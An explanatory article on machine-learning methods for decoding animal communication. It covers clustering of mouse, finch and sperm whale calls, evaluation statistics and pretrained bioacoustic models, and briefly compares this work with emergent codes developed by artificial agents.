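# Decoding animal communication with machine learning, and what it shows about reading codes invented by AI agents

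## What it means to decode a communication system

Animals communicate by sound, sight, touch, scent and, in some species, electricity. Biologists study these signals by recording them, noting who was present and what was happening, and sometimes playing the recordings back to see how other animals respond. In the past few years, many have added machine learning, in which a computer program finds patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a person. They now apply it to the clicks of sperm whales, the whistles of dolphins, and the calls of birds, bats, elephants and primates. The aim is usually called "decoding", which means working out which sounds an animal treats as distinct, how it combines them, and what happens when another animal hears them. Computer scientists face a related problem, because artificial agents that train together can develop signalling systems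 that their designers cannot at first read.

No one has yet translated an animal's communication system. Interspecies Internet, a group that brings together researchers in the field, acknowledged this when it announced a workshop on the subject in 2024. Greenwood (2026), in *AI could help humans "talk" to birds*, reported that two-way conversation with animals had still not happened, and Euronews' *Could artificial intelligence help us talk with animals one day?* (2026) called translation a distant prospect. Researchers have still learned a good deal about animal communication, but judging how much requires using terms carefully.

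### Senders, signals and receivers

When a vervet monkey spots a predator and gives an alarm call, the other monkeys in its group run for shelter. *Using machine learning to decode animal communication* (Rutz, Bronstein, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) uses this as its textbook example. The monkey that calls is the sender, the call is the signal, and the monkeys that hear it are the receivers. The predator is part of the context, which also includes each animal's identity and state, their relationships and past interactions, and the conditions around them.

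Evolutionary theorists define a signal more strictly. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* adopts Scott-Phillips's definition of a signal as an act or structure that affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of this effect, and works because the response evolved too. A push makes another animal move, but it is not a signal because the pushed animal has evolved no response to it. People who work with recordings seldom know the evolutionary history of a sound, so a looser definition is more practical, in which a signal is a sound or other act by a sender that can change what a receiver does.

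We can learn what the vervet's call correlates with, how receivers respond to it, and how to translate it into English. Recordings with good notes are enough to show that the call tends to occur when a predator is in view. To find out how receivers respond, a researcher runs a playback experiment, in which she broadcasts the call from a hidden speaker when no predator is near, broadcasts some other sound as a control, and compares the responses. Translation is harder because "Predator!", "Run!" and "I'm frightened" all fit a monkey that calls at predators and a group that runs when it calls. The translator has to choose between a noun, a command and a report of a feeling, and nothing in the monkeys' behaviour so far favours one of them.

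Correlation and response also don't always occur together. A person's cough predicts a chest infection quite well, and a doctor can use it, but people don't cough to inform the doctor.

Biologists disagree about what happens between a signal and the response to it. *Inferential Communication* sets out the view that a signal carries information in the sense that it reduces the receiver's uncertainty, though it need not have exactly one meaning. *Experimental evidence for heterospecific alarm signal recognition via associative learning* summarises the critics' view that receivers mostly react without awareness to the physical character of the sound, and that selection has shaped the sound to provoke reactions that benefit the sender. Supporters of the information view reply that many receivers seem to have learned what a call is associated with, but the same paper describes the evidence for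 this learning as largely indirect.

The word "decode" suggests that a sender encodes a message and transmits it, and that a receiver then recovers the same message. *Overcoming bias in the comparison of human language and animal communication* traces this "code model" to Claude Shannon's theory of information and to broadcast engineering, and objects that it restricts how researchers think about and study animal communication. The word is too well established to drop, but it does little harm as long as nobody assumes that each call contains a fixed message.

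### Why this is harder than reading a lost script

The Rosetta Stone carries the same decree in Egyptian and in Greek, which scholars could already read. *The code breakers*, the University of St Andrews' press release for the paper by Rutz and colleagues, points out that there is no Rosetta Stone for animal signals. Scholars have deciphered some scripts without a bilingual text, as Michael Ventris did in 1952 with Linear B, the script of Bronze Age Greece. But the language turned out to be an early form of Greek, and the tablets were largely palace accounts of things like oil and sheep. A linguist among speakers of an unknown language has even more help, because the speakers can correct mistakes.

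Researchers who study animals have no bilingual text or informant, and they may not perceive the same world as the animals do. Biologists use the German word *umwelt* for the world as a species perceives it. Bees may attend to the electric fields of other bees, which people miss completely, the bat researcher Yossi Yovel told Advanced Science News' *Could Doctor Dolittle be an AI bot?* (2023). His colleague Oded Rechavi studies nematode worms, which communicate by secreting chemicals, and researchers don't even know how often they would have to take measurements. Some people building the tools therefore have modest expectations. Katherine Zacarian of the Earth Species Project, a non-profit laboratory that applies machine learning to many species, expects an aid comparable to a microscope or telescope rather than a Rosetta Stone that works for every animal, according to Nautilus.

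### Codes that artificial agents invent

The simplest case of an invented code is a naming game between two programs. The sender sees one of four objects (a cup, a key, a shoe or a ball) and transmits one of four symbols. The receiver sees only the symbol and picks an object. Both programs choose at random at first. If the receiver picks the right object, both get a reward, and training makes the choices that led to it a little more likely next time. After enough rounds, the pair will often settle on a convention, such as symbol 3 for the key. A second run from a different random start may settle on symbol 1 for the key, which works just as well.

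The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) defines an emergent language, also called an emergent code, as communication that develops among artificial agents through interaction, without anyone programming it in. Before training, the messages mean nothing, because the environment responds only to the agents' other actions. Any meaning they acquire comes from maximising reward, according to *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024).

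Decoding agents' codes resembles decoding animal communication because both start with signals and no dictionary, and researchers can infer meaning only from the situations in which signals occur and what receivers do. The review *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) describes simulations built to explain basic features of animal communication, as well as attempts to translate agents' codes into English. One attempt matches an English phrase to an agent's message when both have the same effect on a trained receiver, which is similar to a playback experiment. With agents, though, researchers can also inspect the sender's internal values and rerun the conversation with one thing changed, so they can test a decoding method on a case where the answer is available. Field biologists must also find the channels animals use before they can decode them. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent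 Implicit Signaling* (2021) notes that animal communication ranges from explicit to implicit signals, while most work on emergent codes gives agents a dedicated channel and studies only what passes through it.

### The basic tools

Five technical ideas recur in work on both kinds of code.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a sound. Each call can be pictured as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where similar sounds lie close together. The idea became famous with written words. In an early system described in *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), taking the numbers for "king", subtracting those for "man" and adding those for "woman" gave a point near "queen". The problem with animal calls is that "similar" means similar by the standards the model learned in training. *The Double Contingency Problem* (2025) raises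 this objection to large sound models, arguing that a species' signals get their meaning through turn-taking, cultural change and memories that span generations, which acoustic features leave out. The argument is philosophical and includes no experiment, but it identifies a real gap between distances in a model and differences that matter to an animal.

Self-supervised learning trains a model on unlabelled recordings. The model learns to predict a hidden part of the data or the part that comes next. Large language models are trained this way to predict the next word of a text. The method suits animal sound because labels are scarce and because, as Rutz and colleagues note, nobody has to decide beforehand which features of the sound matter.

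Clustering sorts points into groups whose members lie close together. Analysts can cluster embeddings of calls to get a candidate set of units, which are recurring sounds that they will treat as single items. A repertoire is the whole set of units that a species, group or individual uses. Many clustering methods return groups even when the sounds shade into each other, so analysts need to check the candidate units.

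A held-out test scores a model on data that was not used to train it. Without one, a model can do well by memorising. The choice of what to hold out also matters. Suppose all the alarm calls in a collection come from one monkey on one windy afternoon. A model could tell alarm calls from other calls by the monkey's voice or the wind, and it would still pass a test on further recordings from the same afternoon. The voice and the wind are confounds, variables that are correlated with the one of interest and could explain the result instead. A better test uses callers and recording days that are absent from the training data.

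Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable tells an observer about another. For signals *s* and contexts *c* it is

$$I(S;C)=\sum_{s,c} p(s,c)\,\log_2\frac{p(s,c)}{p(s)\,p(c)}$$

where *p(s,c)* is how often the two occur together and *p(s)* and *p(c)* are how often each occurs at all. In the naming game, four equally common objects leave an observer with two bits of uncertainty. If each object has its own symbol, the symbol removes all of it, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If the sender uses one symbol for both the cup and the key, the figure drops to 1.5 bits, and if it picks symbols at random, to zero. Estimates from small samples tend to come out too high, since a few calls and contexts will coincide by luck.

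If the trained receiver is replaced with one that picks the cup every time, the mutual information between symbol and object is still 2 bits, although no communication takes place. Mutual information depends on how the sender uses the symbols, and it measures what an observer could learn from them about the object.

### Five claims of rising strength

When researchers or newspapers announce progress in decoding, they may be making any of five claims.

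1. Recurring units exist. Clustering bears on this, together with checks on whether the same groups turn up in new recordings and whether trained human listeners agree with them.
2. The arrangement of the units is structured. The evidence is statistical: the analyst compares real sequences with a null model, a simple process without the claimed property, such as the same calls in shuffled order.
3. The units predict the caller or the context. Held-out tests and mutual information bear on this, provided that the analyst has dealt with confounds.
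4. Receivers use the units. Here recordings alone are weak evidence, and the strong kind is a playback experiment or another test in which the animal's own response sorts the signals.
5. The units can be translated. Someone has to state in human language what a signal conveys, and the statement has to predict new cases better than rival statements do.

The claims are ordered by how much they assert, and a researcher can skip a step. Biologists who know nothing about call sequences can still show that monkeys respond to a single alarm call. But evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. Even if a machine predicts context extremely well, that does not show that any animal makes the same prediction.

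Translation may be the largest step. Pierucci and colleagues, writing about large language models, distinguish identifying an internal representation from interpreting it. An experimenter might locate a representation, switch it on and off and measure how the output changes, yet have no human concept for what it represents. They argue formally that a model's possible internal distinctions outnumber finite human descriptions, but leave open the empirical question of whether trained models use any of the indescribable ones. Lacking a word for a distinction doesn't make it indescribable. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and an English speaker grasps the difference at once. The distinction between identifying and interpreting also applies to animal communication. Playback experiments could show beyond doubt that bats treat two calls differently, while any English translation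 of those calls remained a guess.

### From a roadmap to a prize

Rutz and colleagues published a paper in *Science* in July 2023 that is a fair record of what the field then hoped for. The group included members of the Earth Species Project and of Project CETI, which studies sperm whales. They proposed first collecting synchronised data on sounds and behaviour, partly with tags that record an animal's voice and movements together. Researchers would then use models to find associations between the two, form hypotheses from these about what signals do, and test the hypotheses in controlled experiments. The group advised starting with captive rodents, bats and birds, because experiments on them are easier to control, before moving on to wild animals that are hard to observe.

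The paper described two main obstacles, a shortage of data and a lack of context. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on hundreds of billions of word-like pieces of text, which the University of St Andrews release equates to over two million books the length of *On the Origin of Species*. Public archives such as xeno-canto hold large numbers of animal recordings, but usually without reliable information on which animal was calling, to whom and in what state. Large pretrained sound models have since eased the shortage of labelled examples, but they can't supply context that nobody wrote down at the time, so the second obstacle has changed less. The paper also warned that researchers might start broadcasting machine-made signals before they understood them. For example, a song played to humpback whales could alter singing across an ocean basin.

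*AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (Yovel and Rechavi, 2023) names three obstacles to decoding animal communication. First, it is very hard to determine the context that an animal sound belongs to, even though generative models can produce new sounds, and people will judge the context from within their own umwelt, the world as they perceive it. Second, someone must validate any contexts that an algorithm finds unaided by measuring animals' responses. Letting the algorithm find them reduces human bias, but algorithms easily pick up spurious correlations. Third, animals may signal about only a few matters, such as alarm and courtship. If so, we could not ask them about anything else, even with more computing power.

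ScienceAlert lists three conditions for their test. The machine must use the animal's own signals, not ones it has taught the animal. It must do so in several behavioural contexts, and the animal must respond measurably, as if to a member of its own species. A robotic honeybee meets the first and third conditions. It performs the waggle dance, which bees use to indicate where food is, and real bees fly to the place. It doesn't meet the second because it communicates only the location of food.

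The test is modelled on Alan Turing's, in which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a person. A generative model could pass by producing the right calls at the right moments, even if nobody knew what the calls meant. Passing would therefore be very strong evidence that receivers use the signals, but it would not provide a translation.

The Jeremy Coller Foundation and Tel Aviv University have since offered prizes based on the idea, with Yovel chairing the judges. The foundation's *Scientists win US$100,000 in 2026 Coller Dolittle prize for latest step forward* (2026) sets out the terms. An annual award of $100,000 goes to research that is non-invasive, demonstrates communication in more than one context with the animal's own signals, and shows a measurable response. A grand prize of either a $10 million equity investment or $500,000 in cash is for a team with which an animal communicates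 independently without recognising that it is dealing with humans. The annual award is easier to win than the original challenge, because when the foundation invited entries for the first round, it accepted work that deciphers an animal's signals as well as work that converses in them. The award went to a study of dolphin whistles in 2025 and one of zebra finch calls in 2026. Coller has "absolute conviction" that someone will crack the code by 2030, but the two annual awards are no evidence for that date because neither required a conversation.

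### The argument over what "decode" should mean

In April 2024 Interspecies Internet and the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, held a workshop to agree on criteria for a successful decoding, partly for a possible award from XPRIZE, which runs large technology competitions. Sara Keen of the Earth Species Project, who took part, reports in *Field Notes* that the participants agreed the work should focus more on how animals communicate with each other in nature than on keyboards and other systems that people teach them. They did not agree on much of the framework, including whether to try to learn what animals think or only what they "talk" about, whether anyone can decode a species' signals without understanding its society, and whether to apply the design features of the linguist Charles Hockett, a checklist of properties of human language such as the ability to refer to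 absent things. The checklist seems better suited to measuring resemblance to language than success in decoding, because an alarm call could score badly on it and still be fully understood.

The group drafted a list of criteria, and Interspecies Internet later published the proceedings as *Animals in Translation*. The meaning of "decoding" remained unsettled, and a follow-up meeting in May 2026, the Santa Fe Institute's *Interspecies* (2026), was planned to examine it more directly. The questions in its programme included how much data is needed to extract a meaningful signal, how to handle signals that resist translation, and whether patterns in an animal's brain or a language model's weights could give any confidence that communication is taking place at all.

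## Finding the units: clustering calls without labels

Before biologists can ask what a call means, they have to decide which sounds count as the same call. For a long time they did this by eye. The developers of *VoICE*, a program for sorting animal sounds, described the standard method for mice. A person looks at a spectrogram of each call, a picture of its frequencies over time, and assigns the call to one of ten accepted types or to a miscellaneous category. Other laboratories use other lists, and the review *Beyond the three-chamber test* found no classification of mouse syllables that everyone accepts. People may also sort calls by differences that are obvious in a spectrogram but don't matter to mice.

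Clustering replaces the person with a program that groups sounds by similarity. Much of the current work follows two papers. Sainburg, Thielk and Gentner (2020), in *Finding, visualizing, and quantifying latent structure across diverse animal vocal repertoires*, ran one set of methods on 19 datasets covering 29 species and more than three million vocal units. Goffinet, Brudner and colleagues (2021), in *Low-dimensional learned feature spaces quantify individual and group differences in vocal repertoires*, studied two species in more detail, the laboratory mouse and the zebra finch. Both teams found that zebra finch song syllables fall into separate clusters, while the ultrasonic calls of mice, which are too high for people to hear, form a continuum. How far to trust this result depends on the procedure, because every step can create or hide clusters.

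### Cutting out the sounds

A program first has to find where each call starts and stops. The usual rule is that a call ends when the sound falls quiet. For *Sparse ensemble neural code for a complete vocal repertoire*, researchers split 3,405 bouts of zebra finch sound into 7,920 calls at the quiet gaps.

Silences are easy for a program to find, but they may not mark the boundaries between a bird's own units of song. Goffinet and colleagues compared the songs of adult finches with those of their tutors. One pupil ran two of his tutor's syllables, A and B, together without a pause. Splitting his song at the silences produced a single long syllable that resembled neither A nor B, so the comparison scored it as a poor copy. The researchers then trained their model on random 60-millisecond windows, without syllable boundaries, and the pupil's song closely matched his tutor's throughout that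 stretch.

Detectors also pick up sounds that aren't calls. In *Circuit and synaptic organization of forebrain-to-midbrain pathways that promote and suppress vocalization*, researchers checked one set of automatically detected mouse syllables by eye and kept 79% of them. Noise that isn't removed can form a tight cluster, because an electronic hum varies less than an animal's voice. Missed calls are a bigger problem than noise because researchers don't know to look for them.

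### Turning sounds into numbers

How distinct the call types in a repertoire look can depend on whether the analyst describes each call by a handful of measurements, such as its length and average pitch, or uses the whole spectrogram. Sainburg and colleagues tried both on 20 syllable types of Cassin's vireo, a North American songbird. They compared the results using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and approaches 1 when each sound lies much closer to its own labelled type than to any other. Eighteen hand-picked measurements scored 0.054 and the spectrograms scored 0.252. They warn against generalising from this, because for zebra finch calls the measurements carry more information about call type than the spectrograms do.

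Goffinet and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together, to learn a description of each call from its spectrogram. The encoder compresses a spectrogram of 16,384 pixels into 32 numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the spectrogram from those numbers as closely as it can. The reconstruction is accurate only if the numbers preserve the spectrogram's most important features. After training, the model used only five to seven of the 32 numbers, yet these accounted for 64% to 95% of the variation in the standard acoustic measurements.

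Training the network to redraw the picture has a weakness. The network can drop a faint detail that occupies a few pixels with little increase in its error, even if mice listen for that detail. The network is also trained from scratch on each dataset, so researchers can compare the numbers from two studies only by training one model on both.

### Reducing the dimensions

Most clustering methods work badly with hundreds of dimensions, and people can't visualize more than three. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and keeps the first few. Groups that are separate in the full space can overlap in the result, just as the shadows of two separate objects can overlap on a wall. The direction of greatest variation may also have nothing to do with call type, and in field recordings it could easily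 reflect the animal's distance from the microphone.

UMAP, which Sainburg and colleagues preferred, links each point to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer pairs. It then arranges the points on a plane so that strongly linked ones stay together. This preserves local groups well but long distances poorly, so two clusters at opposite ends of a UMAP plot may not be especially different.

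UMAP also makes clusters look sharper. With the vireo spectrograms, the silhouette score rose from 0.252 to 0.772 after UMAP, although the sounds and the human labels were the same. The labels suggest that these groups were real. An analyst studying an unfamiliar species has no labels to check against, and so can't tell how much of the separation between clusters was created by UMAP.

Clustering can fail in the other direction when recordings are scarce. *Improving the workflow to crack Small, Unbalanced, Noisy, but Genuine (SUNG) datasets* addressed this for bonobo calls by giving UMAP the hand-assigned labels as well as the sounds. The resulting plot is useful for spotting mislabelled calls, but it is poor evidence that the call types exist, because the labels were part of its input.

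### Drawing the boundaries

K-means is the simplest clustering method. The analyst chooses a number, *k*, and the program places *k* centres among the points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. It produces *k* groups even when the data has no natural clusters.

To choose the number of groups, analysts often run the method with different numbers and look for the "elbow", the point after which adding another group improves the fit only slightly. If the improvement tapers off gradually, the choice of elbow is subjective. Peterson, Choudhri and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised discovery of family specific vocal usage in the Mongolian gerbil*, chose 70 clusters by combining an elbow with what biologists already believed about the number of gerbil call types. This is a sensible way to get a working set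 of units, but it doesn't establish that gerbils have 70 call types.

Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN find crowded regions separated by sparse ones, and keep the clusters that persist as the density threshold changes. They don't need the number of clusters in advance. Sainburg and colleagues compared HDBSCAN with k-means on three sets of birdsong that people had already labelled. They gave k-means the correct number of types, but HDBSCAN still matched the human labels more closely in all three. However, in one illustration HDBSCAN merged three visible clusters into two, and in one set of Bengalese finch song it split single human-labelled types into several. Sainburg and colleagues think such splits often reflect real structure that the human labellers ignored. They may be right, but we can't tell from the recordings whether finches hear the difference.

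Even a real cluster may correspond to an individual or a species rather than a call type. When Sainburg and colleagues mapped the coo calls of macaques, the calls grouped by which monkey had made them, though the program had no information about the callers. Echolocation clicks from two kinds of beaked whale grouped by species. An analyst who pooled recordings from a dozen animals could mistake their individual voices for a dozen call types.

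### Checking whether the groups come back

A grouping should at least reappear in a second run, or in a run on half the data. The group numbers can't be compared directly, because group 1 in one run may be group 7 in the next. The adjusted Rand index avoids this problem by comparing which pairs of items each run groups together.

Suppose a program sorts six calls into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and on another run into {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. Six calls make 15 pairs. Four pairs are together both times (ab, de, df and ef) and six are apart both times, so the runs agree on ten pairs out of 15, or 67%. That sounds respectable, but random groupings would also agree on many pairs. The index corrects for this by counting the pairs that are together in both runs and comparing the count with what chance would give:

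$$\text{ARI}=\frac{\text{together in both}-\text{expected by chance}}{\text{maximum}-\text{expected by chance}}$$

One run puts 6 of the 15 pairs together and the other puts 7 together, so by chance they would share 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs. They actually share 4. The formula uses the average of 6 and 7, or 6.5, as the maximum, so the index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

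A high score shows that the procedure is repeatable. Someone who cuts a rainbow into seven strips of equal width will get the same strips every time and score 1.

### Finches in clusters, mice on a continuum

No single test could prove that mouse calls don't cluster, so Goffinet and colleagues ran several, using 14,270 song syllables from one zebra finch and 17,400 ultrasonic syllables from one mouse.

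One test compared the real data with a null model, a single blob of random points with the same overall spread. Both species' sounds were more clustered than the blob, but on several measures the mouse sounds were closer to the blob than to the finch sounds. The test used the autoencoder's own numbers, so distortion in a two-dimensional picture couldn't explain the result. The team also fitted clusters separately to different parts of the data. The fits agreed almost perfectly on six clusters for the finch, but for the mouse they became much less consistent with more than two clusters.

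In the most persuasive test, the researchers looked for gaps between calls. If calls come in types, there should be no smooth path of real calls from one type to another. The researchers took very different mouse syllables and found chains of recorded syllables that led from one to the other by small changes, but they could not do this with finch syllables.

These results were awkward for mouse research, where many studies had counted call types to compare strains or had modelled the order in which the types occur. Both methods depend on calls falling into distinct types. Calls that form a continuum can still carry information, however. In a larger collection from 36 mice, Goffinet and colleagues found that recordings of the same mouse on different days resembled each other more than they resembled recordings of other mice.

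According to the paper, other mouse strains might have clustered calls. A very large dataset might also hide real clusters by filling the gaps between them with occasional stray syllables, and a small one might make clusters hard to see.

Sainburg and colleagues measured how clustered the sounds of 289 individual animals were and found that songbirds' sounds were significantly more clustered than mammals'. I would not rely heavily on this result, and they also urge caution.

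Some of the recordings came from single birds in soundproof chambers and others from crowds of wild animals. Clustering was also measured after UMAP, which sharpens clusters and may do so more in some species than in others.

### Over 122,000 calls from wild mice

Perrier, Lego and colleagues (2025), in *Ultrasonic signals support a large-scale communication landscape in wild mice*, placed 23 recorders around the territories of four family groups of African striped mice in South Africa for 12 days. Their detection program, which other researchers had trained on rat and mouse calls, produced 247,089 detections. About half were false alarms, mostly electronic noise and harmonics from the calls of a neighbouring species, the whistling rat. The team checked all the recordings by eye and ear and kept 122,619 calls. In a test sample, the finished set contained about 84% of the calls present. The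 sample came only from five-minute stretches with at least 40 calls, so the figure may not hold for quiet places.

The researchers sorted these calls into types from their earlier work on captive animals. In *A cooperatively breeding mouse shows flexible use of its vocal repertoire*, Perrier, de Witasse Thézy and colleagues (2025) recorded 45 encounters between pairs of mice and ran k-means on nine measurements of each call. They doubled the weight of the pitch curve's shape after trying various weights and inspecting the results. The elbow method gave 27 clusters. The team inspected these, merged the ones whose pitch rose and fell in similar ways, and threw out clusters of noise and overlapping calls, which left seven types covering 63,694 calls. The researchers call the method unsupervised, though they made many of the decisions themselves. They also concluded that the repertoire is a continuum,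 apart from one distinctive type, the trill.

Five of the seven types appear in the field study: flat, up, modulated, down and long-down. The program agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 88.74% of 2,123 calls. *Quantifying ultrasonic mouse vocalizations using acoustic analysis* reports a similar result for laboratory mice, with a program that reproduced experts' nine call types 85% of the time. Agreement like this shows that people and programs can apply a list consistently, but they could do the same with arbitrary divisions of a continuous range, such as thermometer readings sorted into cold, mild and warm.

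Rough labels can still support a real finding. At bushes on the border between territories, the share of down calls was 32 percentage points higher than at the nests, with a credible interval from 19 to 48 points. This difference can be real even if down calls aren't a separate type. If the calls form a continuum, a larger share of the border calls fall toward one end of it. The border sample is small, with 1,211 calls against 115,408 from the nests. The team also played recordings to the mice, but varied the group the calls came from, not the type of call, so the experiment doesn't show whether striped mice hear flat and down calls as different kinds of call.

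### Sperm whale clicks and codas

Biologists usually describe a sperm whale's coda by the number of clicks and the gaps between them. In *Rhythm of the Deep*, Sinha and Chavan (2026) asked whether the clicks also differ in kind. Their question overlaps with other researchers' reports of vowel-like patterns in codas. Sinha and Chavan, independent researchers without outside funding, reanalysed public recordings. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its claims changed a great deal between versions.

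The later version covers 1,952 codas from 63 recordings. Eight families of frozen encoders, which are pretrained sound models used without further training, turned the clicks and the whole codas into embeddings. PCA reduced the dimensions of the embeddings, and k-means clustered each model's embeddings separately. Consensus clustering then combined the results by counting how often different models put the same two sounds in one cluster and forming the final groups from those counts. This produced 12 click forms and 32 whole-coda forms.

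The number 32 calls for some caution because the version of the paper dated July 2026 tested six possible numbers of coda groups, from 8 to 32, and chose the largest. Testing larger numbers might have given a larger answer. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all use the same recordings and may all respond to the same background noise, as the paper acknowledges.

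A more basic problem was that the groups at first changed with the order in which the files were stored, which has nothing to do with the whales' calls. K-means can cause this because it starts from randomly chosen points. If the program always picks rows 5, 80 and 312, reordering the files puts different codas in those rows, and different starting points can produce different groups. After the procedure was fixed, shuffling the files left the groups unchanged, with an adjusted Rand index of 1.0. The paper notes that this makes the groups reproducible but not unique.

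They then tested whether click sounds add information to timing. Given only the timing of a coda, a program picked the right form out of 32 in 14% of cases. It was right in 10% of cases when given only the click forms, and in 26% when given both. The recordings came from only four independent sources, and a test across these sources gave *p* = 0.125. With four sources, the lowest *p*-value this test can give is 1 in 16, or 0.0625, however strong the effect, so the result is neither confirmed nor refuted.

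Recording conditions also shaped the click forms. Measurements of loudness and noise alone identified a click's form with a balanced accuracy of 13%, compared with about 8% for guessing. These measurements depend as much on how the microphone recorded the click as on the whale.

The comparison between versions shows how much depended on the data and the controls:

| | July 2026 version | Later version |
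|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,483 codas, with social unit and coda type | 1,952 codas, without those labels |
| Link between click forms and coda forms, above shuffled data | 0.380 | 0.035 |
| Order of clicks within a coda | Almost no effect (0.0008 bits) | Helps predict the next click (0.133 bits), but not confirmed with independently detected clicks |
| Information from the coda before last, above the null model | 0.132 bits | None above the strictest null model (−0.006 bits) |
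| Main claim | Codas have a two-tier combinatorial organisation | Sound, spacing and order contribute different information |

Normalised mutual information measures the link between click forms and coda forms on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). In the later version, it fell to less than a tenth of its earlier value. That version shuffled labels only among codas from the same recording with the same number of clicks, so differences in recording or click count could not produce the link. This restriction probably explains much of the fall, though the data changed too. A small association remained in all four sources.

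The claim about sequences shrank for a subtler reason. Knowing the form of the previous coda helped a great deal in predicting the next one, by 2.62 bits. Knowing the coda before that added another 0.18 bits, and going back a third step added almost nothing. This might suggest that whales follow a rule spanning three codas. To test it, the authors measured

$$\text{added information}=H(X\mid Y)-H(X\mid Y,Z)$$

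where *X* is the form of the next coda, *Y* the form of the last one and *Z* the form of the one before that. *H* is the uncertainty about *X*, in bits, that remains for someone who knows the forms listed after the bar. The quantity is the help that the coda before last gives to someone who already knows the last one.

Knowing the coda before the last one can help predict the next coda even if no rule governs their order. For example, whales might produce forms A and B in random order on Monday, and B and C in random order on Tuesday. If the last coda was B, it could be either day. If the one before it was A, it must be Monday, so the next coda will be A or B. The earlier coda helps with the prediction only by revealing the day.

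Sinha and Chavan therefore compared the real sequences with artificial ones in which each coda depended only on the one before it. When the artificial sequences used one set of transition patterns for the whole collection, the real ones showed an excess of about 0.25 bits. When they kept the patterns of each stretch of recording, the excess disappeared. A longer rule, in which a coda depends on more than the one before it, could still exist, because the stretches average about ten codas and a control that closely copies such short sequences leaves little for a longer rule to explain. The gain in prediction also became uncertain when Sinha and Chavan tested on whole sources they had left out. They now say their controls don't establish a higher-order rule, which is a fair reading of their results.

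### What the animal hears

Calls that don't form clusters may still be distinct categories to the animals that hear them, as consonants are to people. Sainburg and colleagues mapped recorded consonants in the same way as the animal sounds and found that they shaded into one another, although people hear them as distinct. English "b" and "p" differ mainly in how soon the voice starts after the lips open. That delay can take any value, but listeners switch quite abruptly from hearing one consonant to hearing the other. Goffinet and colleagues cite a similar finding in swamp sparrows, whose brains and behaviour respond in categories to gradual changes in syllable length. Mice might also divide their continuous range of calls into categories, though Goffinet and colleagues knew of no evidence that they do.

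Clusters can also exist without mattering to the listener. When a boy's voice breaks, it jumps between two registers in the middle of a sentence. A clustering program would separate the two registers on every run, but nobody who hears him thinks he has changed words.

To test whether a boundary matters to an animal, a researcher can play it a series of sounds that change in equal steps and see whether its response shifts suddenly at the boundary and stays steady elsewhere. Researchers can also train animals to sort the calls, as they have done with zebra finches. Sinha and Chavan had only recordings, and they describe their 12 click forms and 32 coda forms as acoustic groupings that whales may or may not perceive.

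## Pretrained sound models and transfer from human speech

Unlike the autoencoder that Goffinet and colleagues trained for a single study, a pretrained sound model is meant for reuse. Researchers train one large network on hundreds or thousands of hours of recordings, then apply it to species that may not have been in the training data. Some networks trained only on human speech do about as well on many animal tasks as networks trained on animals. The evidence so far mostly suggests that this is because speech and animal calls are alike as sounds. Similarity as communication would be a far more interesting explanation, but it has less support.

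### Learning by filling in gaps

Language models learn by predicting missing words. Sound doesn't come divided into words, so a program has to create units before it can hide and predict them. *AVES* (Hagiwara, 2022) describes how HuBERT, a model developed for human speech, does this, and how Hagiwara applied the same procedure to animal sound at the Earth Species Project.

The program divides a recording into short slices, 50 per second, and k-means sorts the slices into groups by their acoustic measurements. AVES uses 200 groups. The program then hides some stretches of the recording and trains a network to predict the group number of each hidden slice from the sound around it. The training reduces this penalty, or loss:

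$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t\in M}\log p(z_t\mid \tilde{X})$$

Here *M* is the set of hidden slices, *z<sub>t</sub>* is the correct group number for slice *t*, and *X̃* is the recording with the gaps in it. A network that gives all 200 groups equal probability has a loss of 5.3 per hidden slice, and one that gives the correct group a probability of one half has a loss of 0.7. After the first round of training, the program runs k-means again on the network's internal numbers and trains the network a second time. The internal numbers usually give better units than the original measurements.

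The speech model wav2vec 2.0 learns its units during training. It has a codebook, a list of typical short sounds stored as numbers, and matches each slice of audio to entries in the list. Training hides some slices, and the network has to pick the correct entry for each from several options. Training also penalizes the network for using only a few entries.

Neither procedure rewards the network for finding meaning. A language model predicts hidden words, which people use to communicate, whereas HuBERT predicts which group a hidden fiftieth of a second of sound belongs to, and those groups are based on acoustics. The network may also learn longer patterns because they help it fill the gaps, but researchers have to show that it has.

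Hagiwara trained AVES-bio, the main version of AVES, on 360 hours of sound, including about 207 hours chosen because the clips contained animals. He then fine-tuned it, training it further on labelled examples, for each task in BEANS, the Benchmark of Animal Sounds. BEANS has ten sets of recordings, from animals as different as whales and mosquitoes. AVES-bio beat the standard methods on eight of them, sometimes narrowly. It identified the right species in 87.9% of marine mammal recordings, compared with 87.0% for a support vector machine, a much older and simpler method. The gain was larger for detecting the "boing" calls of minke whales, where AVES-bio had a mean average precision (a detection measure from 0 to 1) of 0.629, compared with 0.463 for the next best method.

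Hagiwara also trained a control version on random clips instead of clips chosen because they contain animal sounds. On a scale where the average method scores 50, AVES-bio scored 61.4 and the control scored 61.3, so the extra animal sound contributed very little to the model's success.

### Learning from names and captions

BirdNET and Perch, two widely used bird classifiers, learned to name the species in labelled recordings, mostly from the public archive xeno-canto. According to *AVEX* (Miron, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), both apply EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, to spectrograms. The labels teach the network which differences to ignore, such as whether a robin was recorded beside a road or in a wood.

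Williams, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2024) extended Perch to coral reef sounds in *Leveraging tropical reef, bird and unrelated sounds for superior transfer learning*, calling the new model SurfPerch. Perch 2.0, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, covers mammals, amphibians and insects as well as birds, but still learns mainly from species labels.

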